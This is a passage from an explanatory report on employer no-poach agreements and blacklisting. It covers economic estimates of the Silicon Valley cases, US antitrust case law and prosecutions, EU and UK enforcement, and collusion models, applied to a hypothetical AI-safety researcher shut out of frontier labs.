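The estimate could also be too high. Apple and Google grew quickly after 2009 and might have raised salaries faster than Cisco even without an investigation. Comparing people with the same job title does not solve this, because the growth was specific to those companies. If this growth explained the result, their salaries should have kept rising faster, but Gibson found no statistically significant gap in any year from 2012 to 2017.

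The method also assumes that salaries in the two groups would have moved in parallel if nothing had changed. They moved in parallel from 2007 to 2009, which supports the assumption, but Gibson had no data from before 2007, when many of the agreements were already in force.

Finally, people choose whether to post on Glassdoor, so its data may not be representative. Gibson compared some of the site's averages with the pay of three engineers who had sued, matching them by company, job and year. Salaries differed by about $2,100 on average, but other pay differed by about $32,000, which is another reason to be cautious about the stock bonus result.

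### The estimate for the lawsuit

Unlike Gibson, Leamer had the companies' own payroll records. But he had no such records from other employers, so he compared each company's pay during the agreements with its pay before and after. He adjusted for employees' age, sex and length of service, for each company's revenue and hiring, and for the local job market. From this comparison, he estimated that the technical employees lost just over $3 billion.

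The companies raised several objections to this figure, as Koh recounted. The strongest was about statistical precision. Leamer had records for tens of thousands of employees, but people at the same company tend to get raises in the same year for the same reasons, so the records are not all independent evidence. Once Leamer allowed for this, his key result was no longer statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. He accepted that but said his best estimate of the loss had not changed.

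Leamer's total also depended on his assumptions. Lauren Stiroh, another expert for the companies, found that it fell to $1.8 billion if he did not adjust pay for inflation. Leamer replied that the adjustment was right because employers and workers care about what a salary can buy. Stiroh also moved the start of Intel's participation from 2005 to 2006, which lowered the total by more than $1 billion. Koh did not find this surprising, because Intel employed 40,357 of the 64,613 people in the group.

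The companies also said that Leamer could not separate the effects of the agreements in the lawsuit from those of the recession or other limits on recruiting, such as Intel's arrangements with Apple and Pixar. According to an earlier ruling by Koh that Gibson quoted, Murphy reran the analysis company by company and found no underpayment at Lucasfilm or Pixar in any year. Gibson's own results were inconsistent with Murphy's.

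Koh let Leamer testify. She thought the objections affected how much weight a jury should give his estimate but were not grounds for excluding it.

Leamer and Gibson both arrived at about $3 billion, but the match supports that figure less than it seems to, because Gibson's total relies on Leamer's payroll figure. The totals also measure different things, since Gibson's covers the salaries of all employees and Leamer's covers the total pay of technical staff. It is more useful that both found the agreements lowered pay, using different methods with different weaknesses.

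### Hiring and innovation

A company that knows its staff will stay has more reason to train them and to invest in long projects. *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation* (Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan, 2022) found some support for this at technology companies that had no-poach agreements. These companies were more innovative than similar ones while the agreements lasted, and less so afterwards. Muthukrishnan later wrote that the companies had invested more in research and produced better patents, but that much of the financial gain went to senior executives.

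Workers did not share in the gains. The companies posted more job advertisements than similar firms, but the jobs offered less flexibility, less training and fewer non-wage benefits.

It is hard to know how much of the innovation the agreements caused. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and Google released Android in 2008, and both might have done so anyway. Research on non-compete clauses also points the other way. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, studied changes in how strictly American states enforced these clauses and found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, especially the most novel kind. Both results could be right, because a company may gain from keeping its engineers while other companies lose the ideas those engineers would have brought.

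### No-poach clauses in franchise chains

Eight technology companies are a small sample, and they all ended their agreements at about the same time. Franchise chains are a better test. Many had contract clauses that stopped one branch from hiring another's workers. Between 2018 and 2020, Washington State's attorney general pressed chains to drop these clauses.

Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* that advertised pay rose by 6% nationwide. The campaign affected chains at different times, and pay rises followed the date it affected each chain, which would not have happened if a recession or a change in the minimum wage had caused them. In an earlier draft, the researchers estimated increases of 6.6% in advertised pay and about 4% in pay reported by workers.

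The similarity to the Silicon Valley result is surprising. The technology workers were well paid and well educated, and economists usually expect such people to have more choice of employer and so to lose less when a few employers stop competing.

### People missing from the pay data

None of these studies could detect blacklisting. Gibson's data cover people who had jobs at the companies. If Google had refused to hire an engineer who had criticised Apple, that engineer would not have appeared in Google's salary figures. A small blacklist would also barely affect average pay. If one had halved the pay of 20 people in a workforce of 60,000, the average would have fallen by less than 0.02%.

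Salary figures also can't show whether people kept quiet because they had fewer places to go. One result in the 2019 draft may be relevant. Gibson found no clear reduction in pay for human resources staff, who knew about the agreements. He suggested that the companies might have paid them well to discourage whistleblowing, or that the staff might have looked harder for other jobs, but the data don't show which. Gibson writes that a whistleblower prompted the federal investigation, so at least one person did speak up.

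## When does antitrust law forbid employers to agree on whom they hire?

No court decided whether the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements were illegal, because the companies settled first. The law at issue was Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal statute that bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Under antitrust law, competing employers generally may not agree to stop hiring each other's staff, but each may turn people away for its own reasons.

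Section 1 applies only when at least two independent parties have agreed on something. If Lab A decides on its own not to take Joan Pike back, it has not broken Section 1. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one party. Google and Google DeepMind therefore could not break Section 1 by agreeing with each other not to hire her.

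Prosecutors can charge companies and individuals. The maximum penalty for an individual is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Home Health Agency Executive of Fixing Wages*. Workers can also sue for three times what they lost.

### Naked agreements and joint projects

Courts apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints of trade, because a literal reading would ban almost every business contract. Even a promise to buy steel from one mill stops the buyer from getting that steel elsewhere.

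Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as per se illegal. A worker who sues over such an agreement must prove that it existed and that it harmed them, but not that it harmed the market as a whole. The employers can't defend the agreement by arguing that it also did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing harm to competition against benefits. The worker must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market, which usually requires economists and a lot of data. The employers can then point to a benefit, and the worker can reply that the employers could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

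The choice of test often depends on whether a promise is an ancillary restraint, meaning that it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission cite *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021) on this point. AMN supplied travelling nurses to hospitals and passed some of the work to a competitor, Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. A federal appeals court accepted that AMN needed the promise to work with a competitor without losing staff to it. The court therefore applied the rule of reason, and Aya's challenge failed because it had not shown substantial harm to competition.

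Suppose Lab A and Lab B have no joint project and agree not to hire each other's safety researchers because salaries are rising. Lawyers call this a "naked" agreement. The two agencies regard it as illegal even if nobody's pay falls and even if the labs never carry it out.

A real joint project would not excuse every no-poach promise. If two labs each lent ten engineers to build a shared safety test, a promise not to recruit those twenty until the test was finished would probably be ancillary to the project. A permanent promise covering every employee would be much harder to defend, because the labs would not need it to build the test. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had the same problem when they cited joint projects to defend their agreements.

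### American policy since 2016

The Justice Department charged nobody with a crime over the Silicon Valley agreements. In October 2016 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a tougher approach in guidance for human resources staff. They said they would treat naked no-poach and wage-fixing agreements between employers as per se illegal and open to criminal prosecution, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025).

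The agencies replaced that guidance on 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office. Their new guidelines kept the threat of prosecution and also covered franchise chains, non-compete clauses and algorithms that companies use to share pay data. The guidelines have no legal force, but they indicate which conduct the agencies are likely to investigate.

The FTC's two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the guidelines, but Ferguson kept much of the policy when he became the FTC's chair. In February 2025 he announced a task force to prioritize no-poach and no-hire agreements, among other practices. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in January 2026 that the agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, but it advised companies to watch what the agencies did rather than rely on them. The FTC's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 also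 includes research and investigations into no-poach and no-hire agreements, according to McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes in 2026*. The official position on these agreements in 2026 is therefore close to that of 2016.

Policy on joint projects is less settled. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on possible new guidance, including on labour collaborations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). New guidance could affect what hiring limits AI labs feel able to attach to joint safety work.

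States can also act. In December 2025 California's attorney general settled a case against Packers Sanitation Services, which cleans food-processing plants, over alleged no-poach agreements with its customers. The company agreed to pay $500,000 in penalties. The case relied on state law, which also applies to the AI labs based in California.

### Seven criminal cases

Prosecutors have struggled to win convictions under the policy. Mondaq's *A Labor of Love* counts seven criminal cases that they brought over hiring or pay from December 2020 onwards. No jury in these cases has convicted anyone over a no-poach agreement.

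| Year of charges | Defendants | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Neeraj Jindal and John Rodgers, physical therapy staffing, Texas | Wage-fixing | Jury acquitted both of wage-fixing but convicted Jindal of obstruction |
| 2021 | Surgical Care Affiliates, surgery centres, Texas | No-poach | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| 2021 | DaVita and its former chief executive Kent Thiry, dialysis, Colorado | No-poach | Jury acquitted both |
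| 2021 | VDA and Ryan Hee, nurse staffing, Nevada | Both | VDA pleaded guilty; Hee avoided trial through a diversion agreement |
| 2021 | Mahesh Patel and five others, aerospace engineering, Connecticut | No-poach | Judge acquitted all six |
| 2022 | Four home healthcare executives, Maine | Both | Jury acquitted all four |
| 2023 | Eduardo Lopez, home nursing, Nevada | Wage-fixing and fraud | Jury convicted him |

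In the DaVita case, the judge told jurors that prosecutors had to prove both that a no-poach agreement existed and that the defendants had meant to divide the market for employees and end meaningful competition for them. In the Connecticut case, the judge found that the alleged agreement had many exceptions and that engineers had kept moving between the companies. The judge therefore concluded that no reasonable jury could find that the companies had divided the market.

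Judges and juries have struggled to equate no-poach agreements with agreements to divide up customers, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Obtains First Wage-Fixing Trial Conviction*. Some defendants also argued plausibly that their promises were ancillary to a wider collaboration. The article suggests prosecutors may now concentrate on wage-fixing and reserve criminal charges for the most egregious no-poach cases.

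No-poach agreements can still be illegal despite the acquittals. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but workers who sue need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. Jenner & Block's *The Department of Justice Fails to Persuade Jury*, written after the Maine acquittals, observed that the prosecutions had mostly failed on their facts and that courts still largely treated no-poach agreements as per se illegal.

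Lopez's case had stronger evidence, including messages in which he described a "mutual agreement" with competitors to keep nurses' hourly rates the same. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in custody and a $550,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud*. But the jury had also convicted him of five counts of fraud for hiding the investigation from the buyer of his company. The sentence therefore doesn't show what an executive could expect for wage-fixing without fraud, much less for a no-poach agreement.

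### The warship engineers and the four-year limit

Workers can sue without waiting for prosecutors, but they normally have only four years to do it, and that time may run out before they learn of the agreement.

In 2023 two naval engineers, Susan Scharpf and Anthony D'Armiento, sued many of the largest companies that build and design American warships. They alleged that the companies had agreed by 2000 not to recruit each other's engineers and were still following that agreement. Neither engineer had worked for any of the companies since 2013, so a lower court dismissed the case as filed too late.

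The engineers said they learned of the agreement only in April 2023, through interviews with people in the industry. The complaint quoted those people anonymously describing a "gentlemen's agreement" that executives passed on by word of mouth. One recruiter said that hiring managers called the protected competitors "friends". Engineers could still apply to another company on their own initiative. An executive recalled that when one company hired someone this way, it would call the old employer to say, "We didn't poach him."

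The four-year limit on suing does not run while defendants fraudulently conceal what they did, provided that the workers could not have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Scharpf v. General Dynamics Corp* (Wynn, 2025), a 2–1 majority of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that keeping an agreement unwritten can count as concealing it. The majority saw no reason to treat people who destroy evidence more harshly than people who carefully avoid creating it.

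The dissenting judge, Albert Diaz, replied that secrecy was part of the alleged agreement from the start, so the companies had done nothing further to hide it. In his view, the majority was excusing the engineers from the time limit. This objection is serious because few conspirators put their agreements in writing. But the majority required workers to show more than silence. They must also show that the companies avoided putting the agreement in writing to escape detection, which is easier to infer when an agreement has clear rules, involves many participants and lasts a long time. Eric Schmidt's email about not wanting to create a paper trail would be useful evidence of that intent.

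The decision may not last. The full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case in June 2025, according to Law360's *Susan Scharpf v. General Dynamics Corporation*, and the companies asked the Supreme Court to review it. In their petition, by McGuireWoods (2025) and other firms, they argued that the decision conflicted with decisions of three other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In January the Supreme Court (2026) asked for the federal government's views.

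Several companies then settled on undisclosed terms, as Law360's *Shipbuilders Cut Deals to End No-Poach Claims* (2026) reported in March. The engineers dropped their claims against General Dynamics, which had not settled. In May its lawyer, Verrilli (2026), told the Supreme Court in *General Dynamics v. Scharpf* that the remaining companies had settled in principle or were negotiating. General Dynamics planned to ask the Court to erase the Fourth Circuit's judgment once the case was over. Later that month the engineers dropped their claims against two more companies, but claims against at least three others remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Shipping Design Firms Released From No-Poach Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

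Even if the ruling survives, it binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. A worker suing a lab in San Francisco could cite it, but a court in California would not have to follow it. Wynn noted that one court there accepted a similar argument in 2015, in a case about animation workers whose employers had allegedly met in person or used the telephone to avoid leaving a record.

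### Agreements against a named person

The agreements in these cases covered whole groups of workers. An agreement to keep out Joan Pike alone would be a group boycott, in which competitors agree to refuse to deal with a particular person or firm. Two old Supreme Court cases show how workers can use antitrust law against such a boycott.

In *Anderson v. Shipowners' Association of the Pacific Coast* (1926), associations that included nearly all the owners of American merchant ships on the Pacific Coast controlled the hiring of sailors. A sailor had to register, take a number and wait his turn, and no member's ship would employ him without the associations' certificate. The associations also set wages. A sailor sued, and the Supreme Court held that such a system, if he could prove it, would violate the Sherman Act because each owner had given up its freedom to choose its crew.

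*Radovich v. National Football League* (1957) is closer to Joan's situation than Anderson's complaint, which was about rules for every sailor on the coast. William Radovich played for the Detroit Lions and asked to move to a Los Angeles team because his father was ill. The Lions refused, so in 1946 he broke his contract and joined a team in a rival league. Two years later the San Francisco Clippers, whose league was affiliated with the National Football League (NFL), offered him a job as a player and coach. The NFL told the Clippers that it had blacklisted Radovich and would severely punish any affiliated club that signed him, and the Clippers withdrew the offer.

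The lower courts dismissed his lawsuit because the Supreme Court had exempted baseball from antitrust law and they thought the exemption covered football too. The Supreme Court disagreed and let him sue. As in *Anderson*, it ruled on what the worker alleged and did not decide whether he could prove it.

An employer wanted to hire Radovich but changed its mind after a threat. The NFL was punishing him for joining a competitor, which is an obvious antitrust concern. Neither he nor Anderson had exposed wrongdoing. If several labs instead rejected Joan because she embarrassed one of them, they could argue that their motive had nothing to do with competition and that the loss of one researcher would not affect the market.

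*Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959) would support her answer. A small appliance shop in San Francisco alleged that the department store next door had arranged for manufacturers and distributors not to supply the shop. The Supreme Court let the shop sue even though the only victim was one small business and customers could buy the same appliances from many other shops nearby.

The Court later narrowed the per se rule for boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), when it declined to apply the rule to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It said the rule was more suitable where the boycotters had market power or controlled something the victim needed to compete. Joan could argue that the labs control the only places where she can work on frontier models. But she would have to show that these jobs form a separate market, and the labs would point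 to the universities, startups and government bodies that might hire her.

A court might also allow employers to shut someone out if they have a good reason. In *Molinas v. National Basketball Association* (1961), a federal judge upheld the league's ban on a player who had bet on his own team's games. Labs might similarly defend a joint refusal to hire a researcher who had stolen trade secrets. The comparison is imperfect because a sports league needs common rules to run a competition, while AI labs don't need a shared list of people they won't employ.

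### When each employer decides alone

The biggest gap for dissenters is that antitrust law lets employers each refuse to hire the same person, as long as they have not agreed to do so. Lab B and Lab C could independently reject Joan for an unfair reason, or to punish her for telling the truth, and Section 1 would not apply. Whistleblower and anti-blacklisting laws might help her if she meets their conditions.

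Two labs have not made an agreement just because each notices what the other has done. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors because parallel behaviour is not itself an agreement, though it can be evidence of one.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court made such cases harder to start. A complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, not just describe parallel behaviour and assert a conspiracy. The plaintiff usually has to find those facts before gaining access to the companies' internal emails. Joan would probably know only that two labs had rejected her. The warship engineers got past this stage because people in the industry were willing to talk.

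Courts look for additional evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". One is behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone. Suppose Lab B has been trying for months to hire someone with Joan's skills, offers her a job and then withdraws the offer an hour after a call from Lab A. The timing would support her case, and so would the fact that Lab B gave up a hire it needed. This evidence would not settle the case, since Lab A might have given a bad reference that Lab B believed and acted on without promising Lab A anything.

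An invitation to act together can also be evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors complied with important parts of the request. The Supreme Court held that a court could infer an agreement among the distributors without direct proof that they had spoken to each other, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part. The situation would be similar if Lab A sent Lab B and Lab C an email asking them not to hire Joan, and both then rejected her.

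The federal agencies also look for other signs of an agreement, such as an invitation to act together followed by matching action, or the use of a common intermediary to obtain sensitive information about competitors. A recruiter who works for several labs might therefore be an important witness.

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986), Joan would need evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the labs had acted independently in order to survive summary judgment. A newspaper article about her that every hiring manager had read would therefore give the labs a good defence, since each could have rejected her because of the article without any agreement. If she dissented publicly, such an article probably exists.

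### The European Union and Britain

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. The EU equivalent of a per se violation is a restriction "by object", an agreement harmful enough by nature that regulators don't have to prove its effects.

On 2 June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's employees, exchanging sensitive commercial information and dividing up national markets. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that this was the Commission's first decision against a cartel in a labour market.

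Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo at the time. Their shareholder agreement included limited no-hire clauses for certain employees, which the companies soon expanded into a general agreement not to approach each other's staff. AI companies have similar links, such as Google's investment in Anthropic. An investment gives executives at two competing employers a legitimate reason to talk, but it is not evidence of a no-poach agreement.

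EU law may come to treat no-poach agreements less strictly in unusual circumstances. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Portuguese football clubs agreed not to hire players from one another. Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the agreement would not be a restriction by object if the pandemic's financial pressures justified it. His opinion does not bind the court, which had not ruled as of January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini.

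Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish a concerted practice. A call in which Lab A and Lab B told each other that they would not hire Joan might therefore be easier to challenge in Europe than in the United States. Each lab could still lawfully refuse to hire her if it decided independently.

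Britain has nearly identical rules in its Competition Act 1998, which matter for the many DeepMind jobs in London. The Competition and Markets Authority has told employers that no-poach agreements are illegal, but its first fines in a labour case, in March 2025, were for collusion over pay. It fined sports broadcasting companies a total of £4.2 million for sharing and coordinating the rates they paid freelancers. One company had written that it wanted to "avoid getting into a bidding war". Sky, which had reported the conduct to the authority, also took part but was not fined.

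## Does having only a few employers make exclusion easier?

Exclusion is easier when there are fewer employers, and shutting out one person takes much less cooperation than ending competition for a whole workforce. But if employers share a reason to turn someone away, such as a rumour, having more places to apply helps that person surprisingly little.

*Monopsony in the Labor Market* quotes Adam Smith's 1776 observation that employers, "being fewer in number, can combine much more easily" than their workers. Economists have since studied what makes such combinations last, mostly among companies that fix prices or wages. Their reasoning also applies to hiring, with some changes. The dollar amounts and probabilities for Joan Pike and the labs are illustrations, not estimates.

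### When labs would keep a no-poach agreement

Suppose four labs agree not to recruit from each other. Each saves *s* every year because it doesn't have to bid against the others for staff. Any lab could break the agreement by hiring a rival's best team, for a one-off gain of *g* on top of that year's saving. The others would then start recruiting again, and from the next year no lab would save anything.

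Whether Lab A keeps its promise depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. If *d* is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the agreement is worth *s* this year, *ds* next year, *d²s* the year after and so on, which adds up to *s*/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth *s* + *g* this year and nothing later. Lab A does better by keeping the agreement if

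*d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *s*).

If Lab A gained $500 million by breaking the agreement and invested it at 10% interest, it would earn $50 million a year. Lab A should therefore keep the agreement if the agreement saves it at least that much each year.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, used this kind of reasoning to show why the number of companies matters. In their basic example, *N* companies share a market equally at a high price, and one that undercuts the others briefly gains the shares of all *N* − 1 rivals. The equivalent for the labs is *g* = (*N* − 1)*s*, which makes the threshold for *d* equal to (*N* − 1)/*N*. Four labs would keep the agreement if *d* was at least 0.75, but twenty would need 0.95. The agreement would therefore hold at interest rates of up to 33% with four labs, but only up to about 5% with twenty.

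In practice, the gain from hiring a rival's team need not follow that formula. If each lab saves $50 million a year and the team would bring in $500 million, *d* must be at least 0.91 for the agreement to hold, however few labs there are. A race for talent can therefore break an agreement even among four labs. The $50 million saving is realistic. One of Gibson's earlier estimates gives a loss of $2.7 billion, or about $77 million per company per year if spread evenly over seven companies and five years.

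Innovation also makes agreements less stable. Ivaldi and colleagues considered a market in which an outside innovator might drive out the existing companies in any year. A company that might not survive gives future savings less weight, which has the same effect as a lower *d*. With *d* at 0.9, four labs with equal shares would abandon their agreement if the yearly chance of being driven out was more than about one in six. Steady growth makes agreements more stable, provided no new companies enter, because it increases future savings. A temporary boom makes cheating more tempting because the immediate gain is unusually large compared with the future savings at risk.

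The theory can show which agreements could last, but as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not predict which companies will make one. Experiments in which people play competing companies offer some help. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had groups choose how much to produce and found some collusion between two companies, little among three and none among four or five. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own. They found that tacit collusion, which needs no explicit agreement, fell when the number of companies rose from two to three and again from three to four.

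On this evidence, four labs would struggle to keep an arrangement they had never discussed, but companies can talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication raised profits for any number of companies. Participants in all these experiments set prices or output rather than hiring anyone, so the exact numbers may not carry over to AI labs. The benefit of talking probably does carry over, since the Silicon Valley executives relied on talking to each other.

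### Why agreements about workers may last longer

Masur and Posner (2023), in *Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage Setting in Labor Markets*, argue that collusion among employers can last longer than collusion among sellers. A shop can win a rival's customers with a small discount, but an employer usually has to offer a large raise before someone will change jobs, and its existing staff may then demand the same pay.

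In one example, a company pays each of its 50 employees $100,000 and wants to attract ten more from a competitor by offering $110,000. The new employees cost $1.1 million a year. If the company also has to raise its existing employees' salaries to $110,000, that adds $500,000, so each new employee effectively costs $160,000. This reduces the gain from breaking a no-poach agreement.

Masur and Posner call their argument preliminary and point out that reluctance to change jobs also works against collusion. Employers that compete weakly for staff have less need to collude. They also find it harder to punish an employer that breaks the agreement, because its employees are difficult to lure away.

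In *Wage Fixing*, Gottfries and Jarosch (2025) modelled employers that agree on a maximum wage, and found that such cartels are more likely to form and last when a few employers dominate the market. A large employer has more reason to stay in a cartel because leaving would restart competition across the whole market and raise its own wage bill, whereas a small employer could leave without much effect on anyone else.

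Liu, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Self-Enforced Job Matching*, suggest another reason why no-poach agreements might last. When workers' value depends on their colleagues and workers care whom they work with, a job market can be unstable because companies keep rearranging their teams. Companies that care enough about future profits can use no-poach agreements to stop this. AI research often depends on close-knit teams, so the labs might want these agreements to keep teams together as well as to save on pay.

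### Shutting out one person

At *d* = 0.9, the condition for keeping an agreement becomes *s* ≥ *g*/9. The table shows what this means for different hires.

| Whom a lab could hire by breaking the agreement | One-off gain (*g*) | Yearly benefit each lab needs from the agreement (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Pike | $2 million | $0.22 million |
| A star researcher | $100 million | $11 million |
| A rival's best team | $500 million | $56 million |
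| 580 researchers worth $2 million each | $1.16 billion | $129 million |

The ratio is the same in every row, but a lab could gain $0.22 million much more easily than $56 million. Excluding Joan saves nothing on pay, but it might make employees at every lab less willing to object in public, which would spare the labs some disputes, leaks and delays. For a lab with 5,000 employees, $0.22 million is $44 per employee per year. Excluding one dissenter is cheaper to sustain than a general no-poach agreement because each lab gives up one hire to affect its entire staff.

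The advantage disappears if there are many dissenters. The last row of the table roughly matches the number of Google employees who signed the open letter about the Pentagon deal. Labs would lose more by refusing to hire any of them than by not recruiting a rival's best team.

Highly valued employees are also harder to exclude. According to Masur and Posner, Stigler (1964) observed that a cartel might fix prices for small customers while still competing for large ones. The labs might similarly agree to reject ordinary dissenters but still compete for someone worth $100 million.

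A lab would struggle to hide that it had hired Joan, because she was in the news and her new job would be public. Ivaldi and colleagues found that collusion is harder when companies can cheat secretly. For the same reason, *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) links transparent wages to agreements that hold down pay and prevent poaching.

Lab A might also be able to threaten more than the end of the blacklist. Suppose the labs already have a no-poach agreement that saves Lab B $50 million a year, and Lab A says it will end that agreement if Lab B hires Joan. Lab B would then risk $50 million a year to gain $2 million. The threshold for *d* falls to 2/52, or about 0.04, so Lab B would turn her away even if it cared very little about the future. Google may have made a similar calculation when it gave up the four engineers in Paris to avoid upsetting Steve Jobs.

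Employers could also punish a rival outside the hiring market. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that companies that meet in several markets can use one market to punish conduct in another. In their example, two companies compete alone in one market and with a third company in another. Collusion in the second market alone would require a *d* of at least 0.67, but the two companies can sustain it in both markets at 0.6. Shared ownership and joint ventures can also make collusion easier. AI labs have cloud contracts and investments in common, which could in theory let one lab punish another in this way.

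Excluding Joan might be harder than these figures imply, for two reasons. First, Lab B does not have to tempt her away from a job or raise anyone else's pay to match hers, so the obstacles that Masur and Posner describe do not protect Lab A. Second, the labs may rarely need each other's help. If a lab benefits only when a new dissenter appears, and that happens once every five years, each instance of help must be worth about $1.4 million to justify giving up a $2 million hire. That is still a small sum for a frontier lab, but the trade is less obviously worthwhile than at $0.22 million a year.

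### When each lab refuses alone

Every lab may refuse to hire Joan even if the labs have no agreement to exclude her. Lab A can start by putting her on its own do-not-rehire list. If there are four labs of equal size, this removes a quarter of the jobs she could apply for, compared with a twentieth if there are twenty.

In *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages*, Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin (2019) modeled employers that may refuse to consider a worker again after a failed negotiation. In the model, workers have a weaker bargaining position with a large employer because they are likely to encounter it again. Using Austrian data, they estimated that wages would be about 10% higher if every employer were tiny.

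Now suppose each remaining employer independently refuses Joan with probability *q*. The chance that all *n* of them refuse is *qⁿ*. A researcher who has left one American or British lab and does not want to move to China or France might realistically have four employers left. If *q* is 0.5, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%. With twenty employers, it would be about one in a million.

Employers do not always decide independently, though, because they may read the same article or hear the same rumour. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared source like this makes all of them refuse, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance that they all refuse is then 0.3 + 0.7*qⁿ.

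| Employers | *q* = 0.5, independent | *q* = 0.5, with a 30% chance of a shared cause | *q* = 0.8, independent | *q* = 0.8, with a 30% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | One in a million | 30% | 1% | 31% |

When employers decide independently, having more of them protects Joan very well. With a shared cause, going from four employers to twenty only reduces her risk from 34% to 30% if *q* is 0.5. Adding more employers can't bring it below 30%, because the shared cause affects them all.

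The table also shows why Joan can't infer much from her rejections. Many good researchers get four rejections without having upset anyone. If labs normally refuse half of similar applicants, four refusals should raise her estimate of the chance of a shared cause from 30% to 87%. If they normally refuse 80%, her estimate should rise only to 51%.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that employers decide independently, using data on real employers. It first reanalysed a study that had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. If decisions had been independent, 33% of applicants who applied to four jobs would have been rejected every time, and the actual figure was 29%. For those who applied to 20 jobs, the expected figure was 0.4% and the actual figure was 0.5%. Overall, the results fitted independence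 well.

The researchers then studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and software used their results to decide which applicants to recommend to each employer. On average, it did not recommend 42% of applications. Of the people who applied to four jobs, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the outcomes had been independent. Some employers used the same model, while others used different models that drew on the same games.

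This data shows that a shared source of information can make separate employers reject the same people without any employer asking another to do so, though the data isn't about dissent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls rejection by every employer "systemic failure" and suggests that it becomes more common when hiring systems share components. A rumour about Joan could work in the same way, but nobody has measured how often this happens among AI labs.

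*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that employers with the same opinion of every candidate still can't all hire the same person. Suppose four labs have one vacancy each and rank candidates identically. The first lab hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. If a rumour moves Joan from first place to third, she still gets a job. If it moves her to fifth, she doesn't, though she would if there were twenty labs. So having more employers can help Joan even when they all believe the rumour, unless it makes every one of them rule her out.

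### Would a rival want to hire a critic?

The most obvious objection is that Lab B should be glad to hire Joan. She knows how to test models, she might make Lab B look more responsible than Lab A, and Lab B can get her while others hesitate. She also needs only one offer. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how a "maverick" company, such as one that cares more about immediate profits than its rivals do, can make collusion impossible. Palm and Facebook played a similar role when they turned down no-poach agreements.

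This objection is strong if Joan's complaint was specific to Lab A, but weaker if Lab B also does what she complained about. Suppose Lab B thinks there is a 10% chance that she will start a public dispute there too, which would cost it $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, which cancels out the gain from hiring her. Lab B would then reject her for its own reasons, without Lab A having to ask.

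Managers may also doubt the ability of anyone who has left a competitor. Masur and Posner note that employers are more likely to let go of weak workers than good ones, so other employers treat a departure as a possible bad sign. Joan's public complaint might reassure them by giving a different explanation for why she left, or it might give them a second reason to worry.

Lab B could also hire her but limit what she sees, which would restore her salary but not her access to sensitive research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that labs would keep known whistleblowers away from such research even if the law stopped labs from firing them.

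### Would the secret get out?

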